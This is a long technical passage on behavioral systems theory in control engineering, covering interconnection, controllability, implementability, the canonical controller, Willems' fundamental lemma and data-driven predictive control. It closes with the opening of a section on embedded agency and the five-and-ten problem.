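Disturbances are also a reason to go further and require regular feedback. Belur and Trentelman's theorem covers smooth disturbances. Vinjamoor and Belur allowed jumps and found that all disturbances then stay free exactly when the interconnection is regular feedback. For example, let d be a noise voltage in series with the capacitor, so that w′ = u + d′. With the resistor connected, a jump in d makes the voltage and current jump by finite amounts. With the wire connected, the same jump would require an infinite current.

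This does not rule out every singular controller, because the theorem covers all conceivable disturbances, including some that never act on a given plant. With the closer attached, a sudden push on the door causes no impulse. An impulse would require a disturbance that instantly changed the door's speed or angle.

None of these tests distinguishes observing a variable from influencing it. Julius and van der Schaft point out that a controller may be able to measure a disturbance but not change it. They left a formal treatment of this difference to future work.

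### What each level gives up

- Regular feedback gives up only the labeling of variables as inputs and outputs in advance, and the requirement that a controller process measurements. A loop with proper transfer functions still exists, the controller can start at any moment, and even disturbances that jump stay free.
- Singular feedback also gives up the rule against differentiation, the freedom to connect at any moment, and the separate memories of plant and controller. Their laws remain independent, they still form a loop, and smooth disturbances stay free.
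- A non-regular interconnection gives up the independence of the laws, and with it the loop and the guarantee that disturbances stay free.
- At every level there are still two separately described systems, a fixed plant and a controller that a designer chooses from outside. The plant's laws also stay in force, so a controller can exclude trajectories of the plant but cannot add new ones.

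## What a controller can achieve

A controller can only remove trajectories from a plant's behavior P, so any controlled behavior K must be a subset of P. A controller cannot achieve every subset, and which ones it can achieve depends on how much the plant's past determines its future and on which variables the controller shares with the plant.

### From any past to any future

Willems calls a behavior *controllable* if any past can continue, after some delay, into any future. Precisely, for any two trajectories w₁ and w₂ in the behavior, there must be a delay T ≥ 0 and a third trajectory w in the behavior with

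w(t) = w₁(t) for t < 0, w(t) = w₂(t − T) for t ≥ T.

During the delay, w can do anything that the laws allow.

The circuit with a resistor and capacitor in series, whose law is V′ = I′ + I, is controllable. Suppose the capacitor holds 3 volts with nothing connected to the port, and we want to bring the circuit to rest. Drawing 3 amperes for one second empties the capacitor. During that second I = −3 and V = −3t, which satisfies the law, and afterwards both are zero.

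Now take two savings accounts that earn interest at the same rate and always receive the same deposits u. In a suitable unit of time, the balances obey w₁′ = w₁ + u and w₂′ = w₂ + u. Eliminating u leaves

(d/dt − 1)(w₁ − w₂) = 0.

The savers can choose any path for the first balance, so the system has a free variable. But the gap between the balances is ce^t, and no deposit changes the constant c. A past with a gap of 100 euros cannot lead to a future with equal balances, so the system is not controllable.

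There is a test that does not require a search through trajectories. Replace the symbol ξ in the matrix R(ξ) by a complex number λ. The behavior is controllable if and only if the rank of R(λ) is the same for every λ. For the circuit,

R(λ) = [λ  −(λ + 1)].

The two entries are never zero together, so the rank is always 1. For the accounts,

R(λ) = [λ − 1  −(λ − 1)],

which has rank 1 everywhere except at λ = 1, where it has rank 0. If the matrix has no redundant rows and its rank drops at some λ, then some combination z of the variables and their derivatives obeys z′ = λz, whatever the rest of the system does. Here z is the gap.

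For many purposes, a weaker property than controllability is enough. A behavior is *stabilizable* if every past can continue into a future that decays to zero, and this requires the rank to be constant only over those λ with nonnegative real part. Rapisarda and Willems give the example of a circuit with two parallel branches, one containing a resistor and a capacitor and the other a resistor and a coil. If both resistors are one ohm, the capacitor one farad and the coil one henry, the port obeys (d/dt + 1)(V − I) = 0. The circuit is stabilizable but not controllable, because it behaves like a one-ohm resistor except for a difference V − I = ce^(−t), which decays at a rate that nothing done at the port can change.

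Under Rudolf Kalman's older definition, a system x′ = Ax + Bu is controllable if suitable inputs can take the state from any value to any other in a finite time. This makes controllability a property of one set of equations. If the series circuit's state equation is given a second state variable z that satisfies z′ = −z and affects nothing else, Kalman's test fails, although the port allows exactly the same histories as before. The two definitions agree when the states are themselves the variables of interest. Belur and Trentelman showed that the set of state histories of x′ = Ax + Bu is controllable in Willems' sense exactly when the equations pass Kalman's test. Willems called his own version a "sweeping, but nevertheless natural, generalization".

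### A theorem that "invites protest"

The 1997 paper uses controllability to reformulate pole placement. An autonomous system has a square matrix R. The system's *characteristic polynomial* is the determinant of R, scaled to have leading coefficient 1, and the roots of this polynomial are the poles.

For the series circuit, a controller with the single law a(d/dt)V + b(d/dt)I = 0 produces the determinant

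ξb + (ξ + 1)a.

Suppose the designer wants a pole at −5. Choosing a = 5 and b = −4 gives the polynomial ξ + 5 and the controller law V = 0.8I. An ordinary resistor of R ohms across the port imposes V = −RI and puts the pole at −1/(1 + R), which lies between −1 and 0. A pole at −5 needs a resistance of −0.8 ohms, which is possible only with an energy source, so a controller can achieve some polynomials that no passive device can.

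Willems' Theorem 5 allows any linear differential system to serve as the controller. If the plant has at least one free variable, then for every characteristic polynomial there is a controller that produces it by interconnection. If the plant is autonomous, the achievable polynomials are the factors of the plant's own characteristic polynomial. The theorem does not require the plant to be controllable or even stabilizable, and Willems commented that it "invites protest".

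The accounts show why. The controller can obtain the polynomial ξ + 1 by imposing w₁ = w₂ and w₁′ = −w₁, which leaves only w₁ = w₂ = ce^(−t). These laws rule out a gap from the start, but they cannot close an existing one. If the accounts differ by 100 euros today, they will differ by 272 euros one unit of time later, and nobody who controls only the common deposits can change that.

A crude controller that sets every variable to zero "stabilizes" any linear plant. Wieringa, Padoan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability, Contraction, and Controllers for Affine Systems* that this controller gives n + m outputs to a plant with n states and m inputs, although only m of the plant's variables are open to outside influence. For autonomous plants, Julius, Willems and colleagues (2005) give the example w″ = w in *The canonical controllers and regular interconnection*. This is the law of an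 upright stick that nobody touches. A controller with the law w′ = −w reduces the plant's polynomial (ξ − 1)(ξ + 1) to ξ + 1, which removes all the trajectories on which the stick falls. Belur, Julius and Willems (2003) remark in their lecture slides, *Control as Interconnection*, that such a controller "'tells' the autonomous plant not to allow unstable trajectories."

Regularity, the condition that the numbers of independent laws add up, rules all of this out. In the accounts, the controller's law w₁ = w₂ already implies the plant's law, so the two are not independent. A regular controller that makes the accounts autonomous has exactly one law, a(d/dt)w₁ + b(d/dt)w₂ = 0, and the determinant is then

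(ξ − 1)(a + b).

The designer can choose a + b but cannot remove the factor ξ − 1. More generally, by Theorem 7, regular interconnection can produce exactly the polynomials divisible by the polynomial of the plant's uncontrollable part. That polynomial is ξ − 1 for the accounts. For a controllable plant it is 1, so regular interconnection can produce any polynomial. A regular controller can therefore stabilize a plant if and only if the plant is stabilizable, as in the textbook theory.

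Theorem 6 goes beyond poles to whole behaviors. If the plant is controllable, a regular controller can achieve every linear differential system K contained in P. Trajectories in K satisfy the plant's laws, so those laws follow from K's. The proof uses controllability to rewrite K's laws as the plant's laws plus independent extra ones, which form the controller. This rewriting fails for the accounts with the target w₁ = w₂, because the target has only one law and the plant already has one.

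Belur and Trentelman found the exact condition for plants that are not controllable. Let P_c be the largest controllable behavior inside P. If the controller shares all the variables, it can achieve K regularly if and only if every trajectory of P is the sum of a trajectory in K and one in P_c. In the accounts, P_c contains the pairs with equal balances, so K must include at least one trajectory for every possible gap, though the controller can determine what the savers do about that gap.

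Theorem 9 of Willems shows that if the plant is controllable and the target is autonomous, feedback can work with the inputs and outputs that the installed actuators and sensors fix in advance, although this feedback is in general singular. The design problem is then to find a suitable subsystem of P.

Determining what *regular feedback* can achieve is much harder, and in 1997 Willems called the question largely unexplored. One old part of it concerns controllers without memory that use only the plant's outputs. For a plant with m inputs, p outputs and n state variables, such a controller has mp adjustable numbers and must place n poles, so mp ≥ n is necessary. Willems and Wim Hesselink showed in 1978 that mp = n is not always enough. X. Wang proved in 1992 that mp > n suffices for almost all plants. In 2003, Belur and colleagues still listed the general question as open.

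### Touching only some of the variables

So far the controller could impose laws on every variable. When it can touch only the control variables c, which may overlap with the to-be-controlled variables w, two behaviors limit what is possible:

- The *manifest plant behavior* P contains every history of w that the plant allows with some history of c.
- The *hidden behavior* N contains every history of w that the plant allows while c stays at zero.

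The implementability theorem states that a linear controller acting on c can produce the linear behavior K if and only if

N ⊆ K ⊆ P.

Belur and colleagues describe P as a "limit of performance" and N as a "limit of accuracy".

One direction of the proof is short. A controller cannot add trajectories, so K lies inside P. Zero solves every homogeneous linear equation, so a linear controller always allows c = 0, and K therefore contains all of N.

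For the other direction, one has to construct a controller. The following argument adapts the proof that Wieringa and colleagues give for a wider class of systems. Write the plant's laws as

R(d/dt)w + M(d/dt)c = 0.

Setting c to zero shows that N has the laws R(d/dt)w = 0. Since K contains N, the laws of K follow from those of N, so K has the laws XR(d/dt)w = 0 for some polynomial matrix X. Now let the controller impose

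XM(d/dt)c = 0.

Applying X to the plant's laws gives XRw = −XMc, so the controller's law holds exactly when XRw = 0, which means w is in K. Because K lies inside P, every trajectory in K has a c that satisfies the plant's laws with it, so the controller excludes no trajectory in K.

For the capacitor w′ = u with the target w′ = −w, whether a linear controller can succeed depends on the choice of c. Suppose first that the controller shares only the current u. With u = 0, the voltage can be any constant, so N contains w = 5. This trajectory is not in the target, so no linear controller can succeed. Physically, the charge to remove depends on the voltage, which the controller cannot sense.

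If the controller shares the voltage as well, setting the shared variables to zero forces w = 0. N then contains only the zero trajectory, and the target is within reach. The construction in the proof gives a whole family of controllers,

w′ + w = g(d/dt)(w′ − u),

where g is any polynomial. With g = 0 the controller imposes the target directly, which requires it to constrain the derivative of the voltage. With g = 1 the derivatives cancel and the law becomes u = −w, the one-ohm resistor.

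Belur and Trentelman showed that a regular interconnection can achieve K if and only if K lies between N and P and, as before, every trajectory of P is the sum of one in K and one in P_c. A designer can therefore place the poles of w at will exactly when N contains only zero and P is controllable, and can stabilize the system if N is stable and P is stabilizable.

These conditions reproduce the classical ones. Let w be the state x of a plant x′ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx, and let c consist of u and y. The hidden behavior N then contains the motions with x′ = Ax and Cx = 0, which the sensors do not register. N contains only zero exactly when the plant is *observable* in the textbook sense, meaning that inputs and outputs together determine the state. The behavioral version needs neither a state nor a division into inputs and outputs, and it distinguishes what the designer cannot observe from what no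 controller can influence.

### The canonical controller

A designer can use the theorem to check whether a target is possible. If any controller can achieve the target, the *canonical controller* does. Julius and colleagues build it by connecting a copy of the plant backwards to the target. It allows a history c of the shared variables if the target contains some history v that the plant allows together with c.

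For the capacitor with both variables shared, the copy of the plant demands v = w and v′ = u, and the target demands v′ = −v. The canonical controller therefore has two laws,

w′ = u and w′ = −w.

This controller produces the right behavior, but the first of its two laws repeats the plant's only law. Of the three laws in total, only two are independent, so the interconnection is not regular. The resistor achieves the same result with the single law u = −w, and its interconnection with the plant is regular.

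This is typical of canonical controllers, which Julius and colleagues call "maximally irregular", meaning that a canonical controller is regular only if every controller that achieves the same target is regular. They also proved that all these controllers are regular exactly when the plant alone doesn't restrict the shared variables. The capacitor's law relates w to u, so a controller that shares both can duplicate that law. If only u is shared, the plant doesn't restrict it, and duplication is impossible.

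In that second case no controller can implement the target, but the recipe still gives the smallest implementable behavior that contains it. The recipe allows currents of the form u = −be^(−t), which lead to voltages w = a + be^(−t). The voltage settles at a level a that the controller can neither measure nor correct.

The canonical controller is rarely usable as it stands, so the next step is to replace it with a regular one. *Parametrization of the regular equivalences of the canonical controller and its applications* (Julius, Polderman and van der Schaft, 2007) describes all regular controllers that have the same effect. For the capacitor with both variables shared, these controllers are the family with the polynomial g above, up to a constant factor.

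### Must a good controller contain a model?

Belur and colleagues relate the copy of the plant inside the canonical controller to the *internal model principle*, a group of results in control theory dating back to the 1970s. Under suitable assumptions, a controller that completely cancels a lasting disturbance must contain a model of whatever generates the disturbance.

A constant stray current d flowing into the capacitor is the simplest case:

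w′ = u + d, d′ = 0.

With the resistor's law u = −w, the voltage settles at w = d instead of zero, the same kind of standing error as that of the cruise control and the heater. A controller with memory can remove it. Let

z′ = w, u = −2w − z.

Differentiating the capacitor's law and substituting gives w″ + 2w′ + w = 0, so the voltage decays to zero for any d, and the controller's memory z approaches d. Once the voltage is zero, the controller keeps supplying the current −d although it no longer measures any error. z then satisfies z′ = 0, the same equation as the disturbance. To cancel a hum of fixed frequency, the controller would need an oscillator of that frequency.

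The internal model principle resembles the canonical controller only in part. Under the principle, every successful controller must contain a model of the disturbance, whereas the canonical controller contains a model of the plant and is only one solution among many. The resistor, for example, achieves the target without a copy of the capacitor. A copy of the plant therefore guarantees success where success is possible, but it is not necessary, and it is what makes the controller repeat the plant's laws.

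*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives the unclear phrase "contain a model" an exact definition for systems that move in discrete steps. For systems without inputs, M models X if there is a map from the states of X onto the states of M that respects the dynamics, meaning that moving X one step and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then moving M one step. In the capacitor example, once the voltage is zero, the map takes each value of d to the equal value of z, and both stay constant.

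They then list the principle's three assumptions. First, the environment generates disturbances and receives no inputs. Second, the environment and plant eventually enter a set of desired states and stay there. Third, from then on the controller evolves as if it received nothing from the plant. Together, these assumptions imply that the controller models the whole settled system, including the plant and the controller itself. To conclude that it models the environment alone, one must also assume that each settled state of the environment goes with exactly one state of everything else. Baltieri and colleagues consider this additional assumption strong and hard to justify. The third assumption also excludes many ordinary controllers, because a controller that has to keep reacting to noise always depends on the plant.

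The definition of a model is also easy to satisfy. A controller that has only one state once the system has settled always satisfies it, because everything maps onto that state. Under this definition, the principle does not guarantee that the model carries any information.

The Bayesian part of the paper connects such models to theories of the mind that treat an organism as reasoning about hidden causes. In *Bayesian filtering*, a system keeps a belief about a changing hidden state and revises it with each observation. Baltieri and colleagues show that an observer can always interpret an internal model, in the control theorist's sense, in this way, with beliefs that are sets of possible states without probabilities. For example, the observer may read the value z = 2 as the belief that the stray current is 2 amperes. This is a degenerate case of filtering, because the belief follows the hidden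 state as it changes and no observation ever revises it. The result therefore supports calling a regulated controller a predictor, but it gives little support to the stronger idea that the controller learns from what it measures.

### Plants that are not linear

The proof that N must lie inside K relied on a linear controller allowing c = 0. In *Achievable behavior of general systems*, van der Schaft (2003) extended the study of what a controller can achieve beyond linear systems to systems of any kind, and gave conditions that are always sufficient and often necessary.

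Julius and van der Schaft (2004), in *A behavioral framework for compositionality*, state the condition for plants they call *homogeneous*, meaning that if two histories of w are both compatible with one history of c, they are compatible with exactly the same histories of c. The histories of w then fall into classes whose members the controller cannot distinguish. A target is achievable if and only if it lies inside P and contains all or none of each class. Linear plants are homogeneous, and two histories belong to the same class when they differ by a member of N, so the requirement on classes reduces to N ⊆ K. The same test applies to *supervisory control*, where the trajectories are strings of events and a supervisor can observe and block only some types of event. The supervisor must treat two strings alike if they differ only in events that it does not observe.

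Without homogeneity, the canonical controller can fail even though another controller works. Consider a valve with a lever. When the lever is locked, the valve is shut; when it is free, the valve may be open or shut. The designer wants the valve shut and can touch only the lever. The canonical controller allows every lever position compatible with a shut valve, including free, so the valve may still open. A second canonical controller, which Julius and colleagues also treat, allows a history c only if *every* history of w that can accompany it belongs to the target, so it locks the lever. For any plant, linear or not, this controller produces the largest implementable behavior inside the target.

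Between linear and general systems lie *affine* ones, whose laws contain constant terms. Take a tank whose level rises by one unit per hour in addition to whatever a pump does:

w(t + 1) = w(t) + u(t) + 1.

An empty tank with the pump off does not stay empty, so the zero trajectory is not in the behavior and the old definition of N does not apply. Wieringa and colleagues instead define N using differences between trajectories. Two trajectories of this tank with the same u differ by a constant, so if the controller shares only u, the new N consists of the constants. An affine controller can achieve a target K if and only if K lies inside P and, for any one trajectory w₀ in K, K also contains w₀ + n for every n in N.

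They also asked when the controller needs constant terms. Linear controllers are enough to make all trajectories converge to one another by regular interconnection. If the controller also shares w, the law u = −½w turns the tank into w(t + 1) = ½w(t) + 1, and the level approaches 2 from any starting value. A constant term in the controller lets the designer move this resting point. With u = −½w + 2, the tank settles at 6, at the same rate.

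## Control from recorded trajectories

Every controller so far was designed from the plant's laws. An engineer who has only a recording of the plant in operation would usually fit a model to it and then design a controller for the model. The behavioral approach defines a system as the set of its trajectories, so the recording is already part of the system. For a linear time-invariant plant, a short recording can be enough to produce all the other trajectories.

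Such a plant could repeat any stretch of the recording at another time, or follow any sum or multiple of such stretches. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) starts from this observation. It is harder to know when these combinations include every trajectory.

### Five samples in place of an equation

Take a tank whose level y, measured from a reference mark, changes in each step by the inflow u:

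y(t + 1) = y(t) + u(t).

Suppose that nobody knows this law, but someone has recorded five samples:

u = 0, 0, 1, 0, 0
y = 0, 0, 0, 1, 1

Cut the record into overlapping windows of two samples and write each window as a column:

| | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First inflow | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second inflow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First level | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second level | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

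A matrix made of shifted pieces of one record like this is called a *Hankel matrix*. Window 1 contributes nothing, and the other three columns are independent, so the rank is 3. Adding a times window 2, b times window 3 and c times window 4 gives

inflows b, a and levels c, b + c.

Since a, b and c can be any numbers, the combinations are exactly the windows in which the second level equals the first level plus the first inflow. With a = 3, b = −2 and c = 5, the inflows are −2 and 3, and the levels are 5 and 3. The tank can follow this trajectory, although its level never rose above 1 in the recording. A window that begins with inflow 3 and level 3 continues the trajectory, and the next level is 6.

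A designer can also recover the equation from the matrix. In every column, the first inflow plus the first level minus the second level is zero, which is the tank's law. The matrix and the equation describe the same behavior, so the designer can work with either.

### The fundamental lemma

Willems, Rapisarda and colleagues proved the general result, which control theorists now call the *fundamental lemma*, in *A note on persistency of excitation* (2005). It applies to a discrete-time linear time-invariant plant with n state variables. The plant must be controllable, meaning that any past trajectory can eventually be steered into any future one. The recorded input must also be *persistently exciting* of order L + n, meaning that no fixed linear relation holds among L + n successive inputs throughout the record. The recorded windows of L samples then span all the plant's trajectories of length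 L.

If L is at least the number of steps that the plant's laws reach back, the Hankel matrix has rank

mL + n.

The designer can choose m inputs at each of L instants, and n more numbers fix the starting state. For the tank, this makes 1·2 + 1 = 3 numbers in total. The excitation condition requires at least (m + 1)(L + n) − 1 samples, which is five for the tank. The record above therefore has the minimum length the condition allows.

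Willems and colleagues found it "somewhat surprising" that the input has to vary over stretches longer than the windows themselves. A less varied record shows why:

u = 2, 0, −2, 0, 2
y = −1, 1, 1, −1, −1

These samples satisfy the tank's law, but every inflow is the negative of the one two steps earlier, so the input is persistently exciting only of order 2. The windows of two samples now have rank 2. They all satisfy 2y(t) + u(t) + u(t + 1) = 0, which is not a law of the tank, so no linear combination of them gives the trajectory of a tank that stays at level 1 with no inflow. If the level starts at 0 instead of −1, the same inflows give rank 3, so the failure depends on the starting level.

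The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the windows satisfied a law that the plant does not impose. This law and its shifts by 1 to n steps would give n + 1 extra laws for windows of length L + n. The excitation condition allows only n, so some combination of the extra laws must follow from the plant's own. If the plant is controllable, the original law must then follow too, which contradicts the assumption.

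The last step fails for a plant that is not controllable. If two savings accounts receive the same deposits and start with equal balances, every recorded window has equal balances, however varied the deposits. Combining the windows can never produce unequal balances, although the plant allows them. *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* (2021) shows that, even without controllability, the windows still span all trajectories whose initial state lies in a certain subspace.

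Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2025) showed in *A New Perspective on Willems' Fundamental Lemma* that the excitation condition cannot be weakened if one input has to work for every controllable plant with n state variables. For any input that is not persistently exciting of order L + n, they construct such a plant and a starting state for which the windows do not span all trajectories. A weaker condition can be enough for a particular plant. In one of their examples, with two state variables and windows of length one, three samples suffice, whereas the lemma requires at least five.

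Partial knowledge of the plant can also shorten the record needed. *On Controllability and Persistency of Excitation in Data-Driven Control* replaces n in the condition with the degree of the minimal polynomial of the state matrix A, the lowest-degree polynomial that gives zero when A is substituted into it. For two identical tanks, each with its own pump, A is the identity, so this degree is 1, while n is 2. For windows of two samples, the minimum record length falls from eleven samples to eight. An engineer who cannot run a plant for long can also combine several short recordings, provided their inputs are varied enough when taken together.

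### Planning with recorded windows

In 2019 Coulson, Lygeros and Dörfler turned the lemma into a control method, *data-enabled predictive control*, or DeePC. The engineer first records the plant with a varied input and builds the Hankel matrix. Its rows are split into a past window, long enough to determine the plant's state, and a future window. The controller then repeats four steps:

1. Take the latest measured inputs and outputs as the past.
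2. Consider all combinations of the recorded columns whose past part matches these measurements. Their future parts are the trajectories that the plant can still follow.
3. Choose the future with the lowest cost, subject to any limits on inputs and outputs.
4. Apply the first planned input, discard the rest, measure again and return to step 1.

For the tank, a past window of one sample and a future window of two are enough. Windows of three samples require excitation of order 4, which a record of seven samples with a single inflow of 1 in the middle provides. Suppose the last measurement was a level of 4 with no inflow, and the cost is the sum of the squares of the future levels and inflows. The next level is 4 whatever the controller does now. With future inflows u₁ and u₂, the cost is

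4² + (4 + u₁)² + u₁² + u₂²,

which is lowest for u₁ = −2 and u₂ = 0. The controller drains 2 units, which brings the level to 2. It then plans again and drains 1 unit instead of the 0 it had planned for that step. The level continues to halve, as if the controller imposed the law u = −y/2.

The controlled behavior is still a subset of the plant's behavior, as in Willems' definition of control. But the engineer has to know which variables the actuators set, so DeePC again labels variables as inputs and outputs, a distinction Willems had removed from the definition of a system.

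With exact data, DeePC should control the plant exactly as well as a controller based on a correct model, because the data and the model describe the same set of trajectories. Preciado tested this in *A Measure-Theoretic Formulation of Behavioral Systems* (2026) on a simulated plant with one input, one output and two state variables. The test used 80 noise-free samples and windows of six samples, two past and four future. The Hankel matrix had rank 8, as the formula mL + n requires. The task was to bring the output close to 1 with little control effort, while limiting how much the later outputs varied over a random set of starting states.

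The design based on the Hankel matrix and the design based on the plant's true equations both had an expected cost of 1.6000189. Both set all four inputs at once, without replanning, so the test supports the prediction step of DeePC but not the whole loop. It also gives no reason to expect better control from skipping the model, because with exact data an engineer could have fitted the true equations too.

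### What noise does to the matrix

A behavior either contains a trajectory or does not, so even a small measurement error can produce a record that no trajectory of the plant matches. Suppose the second level in the first tank record is measured as 0.1 instead of 0. Window 1 then has inflows 0 and 0 and levels 0 and 0.1. The Hankel matrix now has rank 4, so combinations of its columns include *every* window of two samples. For example, multiplying window 1 by ten gives a tank level that rises from 0 to 1 with no inflow.

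An optimizer will exploit this. Suppose the level should rise by 4 and the cost is the square of the inflow. A real inflow of 4 has a cost of 16, while forty times window 1 appears to give the same rise at zero cost. *Regularization* adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients. With a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of their squares, the total cost is 160 for the false rise and 17.6 for the real inflow, which is four times window 3. Because the past measurements are also noisy, regularized versions of DeePC often let the past part of the trajectory differ slightly from them, but penalize the difference.

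The lemma's guarantee does not carry over to the regularized problem, because the penalty discourages false trajectories without excluding them. The plan relies on false trajectories if the penalty is too weak, but too strong a penalty also suppresses good plans, since they need nonzero coefficients too. According to Preciado, the guarantees of regularized DeePC depend on further assumptions about the model and the optimization. *Behavioral Systems Theory Meets Machine Learning* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites later versions of DeePC with stability and robustness certificates.

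Another remedy is to reduce the matrix to the rank it should have, keeping only its mL + n strongest directions. This requires knowing n. Preciado added noise to the outputs in his 80-sample record, at five levels besides zero, with 20 records per level. He designed a separate policy from each record, using the correct rank, and ran it on the true plant. Every policy met the limit on output variance according to its own estimated behavior. Many exceeded it on the plant:

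| Standard deviation of the noise | Median cost | Policies over the limit | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6000 | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 1.6000 | 8 of 20 | 1.1% |
| 0.003 | 1.6000 | 9 of 20 | 3.3% |
| 0.01 | 1.6003 | 9 of 20 | 11.3% |
| 0.03 | 1.6022 | 12 of 20 | 37.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.6276 | 15 of 20 | 157.6% |

The cost barely changes until the noise is large, but some runs violate the limit even at the lowest noise level. A designer who checks only average performance would miss these violations.

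Preciado also proved a bound on how far the estimated behavior can be from the true one, given Gaussian noise and a known n. He measures this distance as the root-mean-square amount by which the trajectories of one random ensemble must shift to reproduce another. At a noise level of 0.01, the median distance for the ensemble he tested was 0.0017, while the bound, which holds with 95% probability, was 0.24. At a noise level of 0.1, the bound is uninformative. The bound applies to the set of trajectories, so it does not guarantee that a controller designed from that set will stay within its limits.

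### Probabilities over trajectories

Willems' 2013 paper *Open Stochastic Systems* includes noise in the definition of a system instead of treating it as an error in the data. For example, a one-ohm resistor with current I and a random noise voltage e has voltage V = I + e. The model assigns a probability to the event that V − I lies between −0.1 and 0.1. It doesn't assign one to the event that V lies between 1 and 2, because V also depends on what someone connects to the resistor. If a source fixes the current at 2 amperes, then V = 2 + e, and the second event also has a probability.

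An open stochastic system consists of a set of outcomes, a limited family of events and a probability for each event. When two independent systems are joined, their probabilities multiply, provided that no event receives two conflicting values. Two noise laws for the same quantity V − I violate this compatibility condition, much as two deterministic systems with the same law have no regular interconnection. Willems' definition does not include a method for obtaining the probabilities from a recording.

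Preciado's formulation keeps the set of allowed trajectories and considers all probability distributions that give it probability 1. This helps even when the plant is nonlinear, because any mixture of these distributions also gives the set probability 1, while an average of allowed trajectories may not be allowed. For example, under the law x(t + 1) = x(t)² + u(t) with no input, x can stay at 0 or at 1. The average of these two trajectories, a constant ½, violates the law because ½ squared is ¼. Choosing between the two by coin toss always gives a trajectory that satisfies it.

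Distributions over whole trajectories also contain information that separate distributions for each instant do not. In one of Preciado's examples, the state starts at 0, moves to +½ or −½ with equal probability, returns to 0 and then moves to +½ or −½ again. One controller remembers the first sign and chooses the opposite sign the second time, while another tosses a coin. At each instant, the two controllers produce the same distribution of states and inputs. But the product of the two nonzero states is always −¼ with the first controller and averages zero with the second. A designer who needs the signs to alternate can express that requirement only by relating states at different times.

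For controllable linear plants with noise-free data, a version of the fundamental lemma holds for distributions. Every distribution over allowed trajectories can be produced by choosing the coefficients of the recorded windows at random. In the tank example, a, b and c are drawn from a joint distribution. Limits on the means, variances and correlations of the trajectories then become limits on the distribution of the coefficients. The description therefore remains exact when the starting state or planned input is random, but noise in the recording still makes it inexact.

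If random disturbances act on the plant itself, the recording has to include them. Preciado describes an earlier stochastic lemma by Pan, Ou and Faulwasser, which requires the recorded inputs and disturbances to be varied enough when taken together. *Behavioral Theory for Stochastic Systems?* (2022) surveys this line of work. Preciado's own extension to random dynamics assumes that the probabilities of moving between states are known, and he leaves open how to replace them with data.

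### Learning a nonlinear behavior

Wieringa and colleagues note that most results in this field remain confined to linear systems. Affine plants need only a small change, which is that the coefficients used to combine recorded trajectories must add up to 1. In the tank that gains one unit per step by itself, for example, the levels (0, 1) and (1, 2) are both possible with no inflow. Their sum, (1, 3), is not possible, but twice the second window minus the first gives (2, 3), which is.

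Some nonlinear plants become linear when the modeler adds suitable functions of the state as new variables, a technique called *Koopman embedding*. Suppose x₁ halves at every step and x₂(t + 1) = x₂(t) + x₁(t)² + u(t). Adding z = x₁² as a third variable makes all the laws linear, since z shrinks to a quarter at every step. The input does not affect x₁ or z, so the enlarged system is not controllable. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for Nonlinear Systems with Koopman Linear Embedding* (2024) starts from a version of the lemma that does not require controllability, but instead requires the recorded inputs and states together to have full rank. The lemma remains exact in such cases, but only if an exact embedding exists.

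Yan and colleagues instead train neural networks to learn the behavior. In the tank, the three numbers a, b and c describe a window of four numbers. Yan and colleagues prove that windows from nonlinear plants can similarly be reduced to a smaller set of numbers, which they call the *intrinsic state*. One network compresses windows into this state, and another reconstructs the windows from it. A third network selects the controlled behavior by mapping each state to the next, and a fourth learns an energy-like function whose value should decrease at every step. Training all four together favors a description of the plant that is also convenient for control.

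Yan and colleagues tested the method, called CALIB, on a simulated drone with three inputs. The networks received the drone's position but not its heading. The researchers had 110,000 trajectories of 201 samples each and reserved 10,000 trajectories for testing. A window of five samples contained 30 numbers, and the intrinsic state had 19, with 15 for the inputs and 4 for the drone's state. Starting far from the target, the drone flew close to it but settled with a small offset, which they think may come from training errors that matter more near the target.

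Their stability theorem guarantees exponential convergence if the learned functions satisfy its conditions exactly for every possible state. Training only makes the violations small on the recorded examples, so the theorem does not cover the trained networks. It also assumes noise-free data. For linear plants, Yan and colleagues have a stronger result, which lets a computer check from the Hankel matrix whether a linear controlled behavior with a given rate of convergence exists. In simulation near the target, a controller designed this way flew the drone more smoothly than DeePC, and the drone ended closer to the target. They show this in plots but don't report numerical errors.

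Yan and colleagues argue that a learning method should not impose cause and effect, because data show which values occur together, not which of them produced the others. This agrees with Willems' view of physical laws, but Preciado's experiments with noisy data show a drawback. In his plant, as in the tank, the first future output is already fixed when the controller acts. A behavior estimated from noisy data can violate this constraint, so the controller may plan to change an output that no input can still affect.

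## Cartesian frames: agent and environment as a choice of description

In Willems' account of control, a designer stands outside the plant and selects a controller for it. Most theories of rational choice similarly place the decision-maker outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call such decision-makers *dualistic* agents and ask what changes when the agent is part of its world.

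"Embedded Agency" gives the example of Alexei, a dualistic agent who is playing a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen and affects it only through the buttons, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can model the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, has the same structure. It exchanges actions, observations and rewards with an environment in turns, and it considers every computable environment. AIXI is not computable, so none of those environments can contain it.

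Emmy, by contrast, lives in the real world. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and she can reason about those parts and change them. She also has no fixed channels for observation and action. If her world contains a copy of her running the same program, she may think her decision controls both copies or only one, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself.

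Such an agent can get even a trivial choice wrong. Suppose a program that knows its own source code can take either five dollars or ten. It searches for a proof that taking the five yields more than taking the ten, takes the five if it finds one, and otherwise takes the ten. If it finds a proof that taking the five yields $5 and taking the ten yields nothing, it takes the five. The claim about the ten is then true, because the program does not take the ten and a false premise implies anything. Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, guarantees that such a proof exists, so the program always takes the five dollars if it has enough time to search.

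### Options as rows, circumstances as columns

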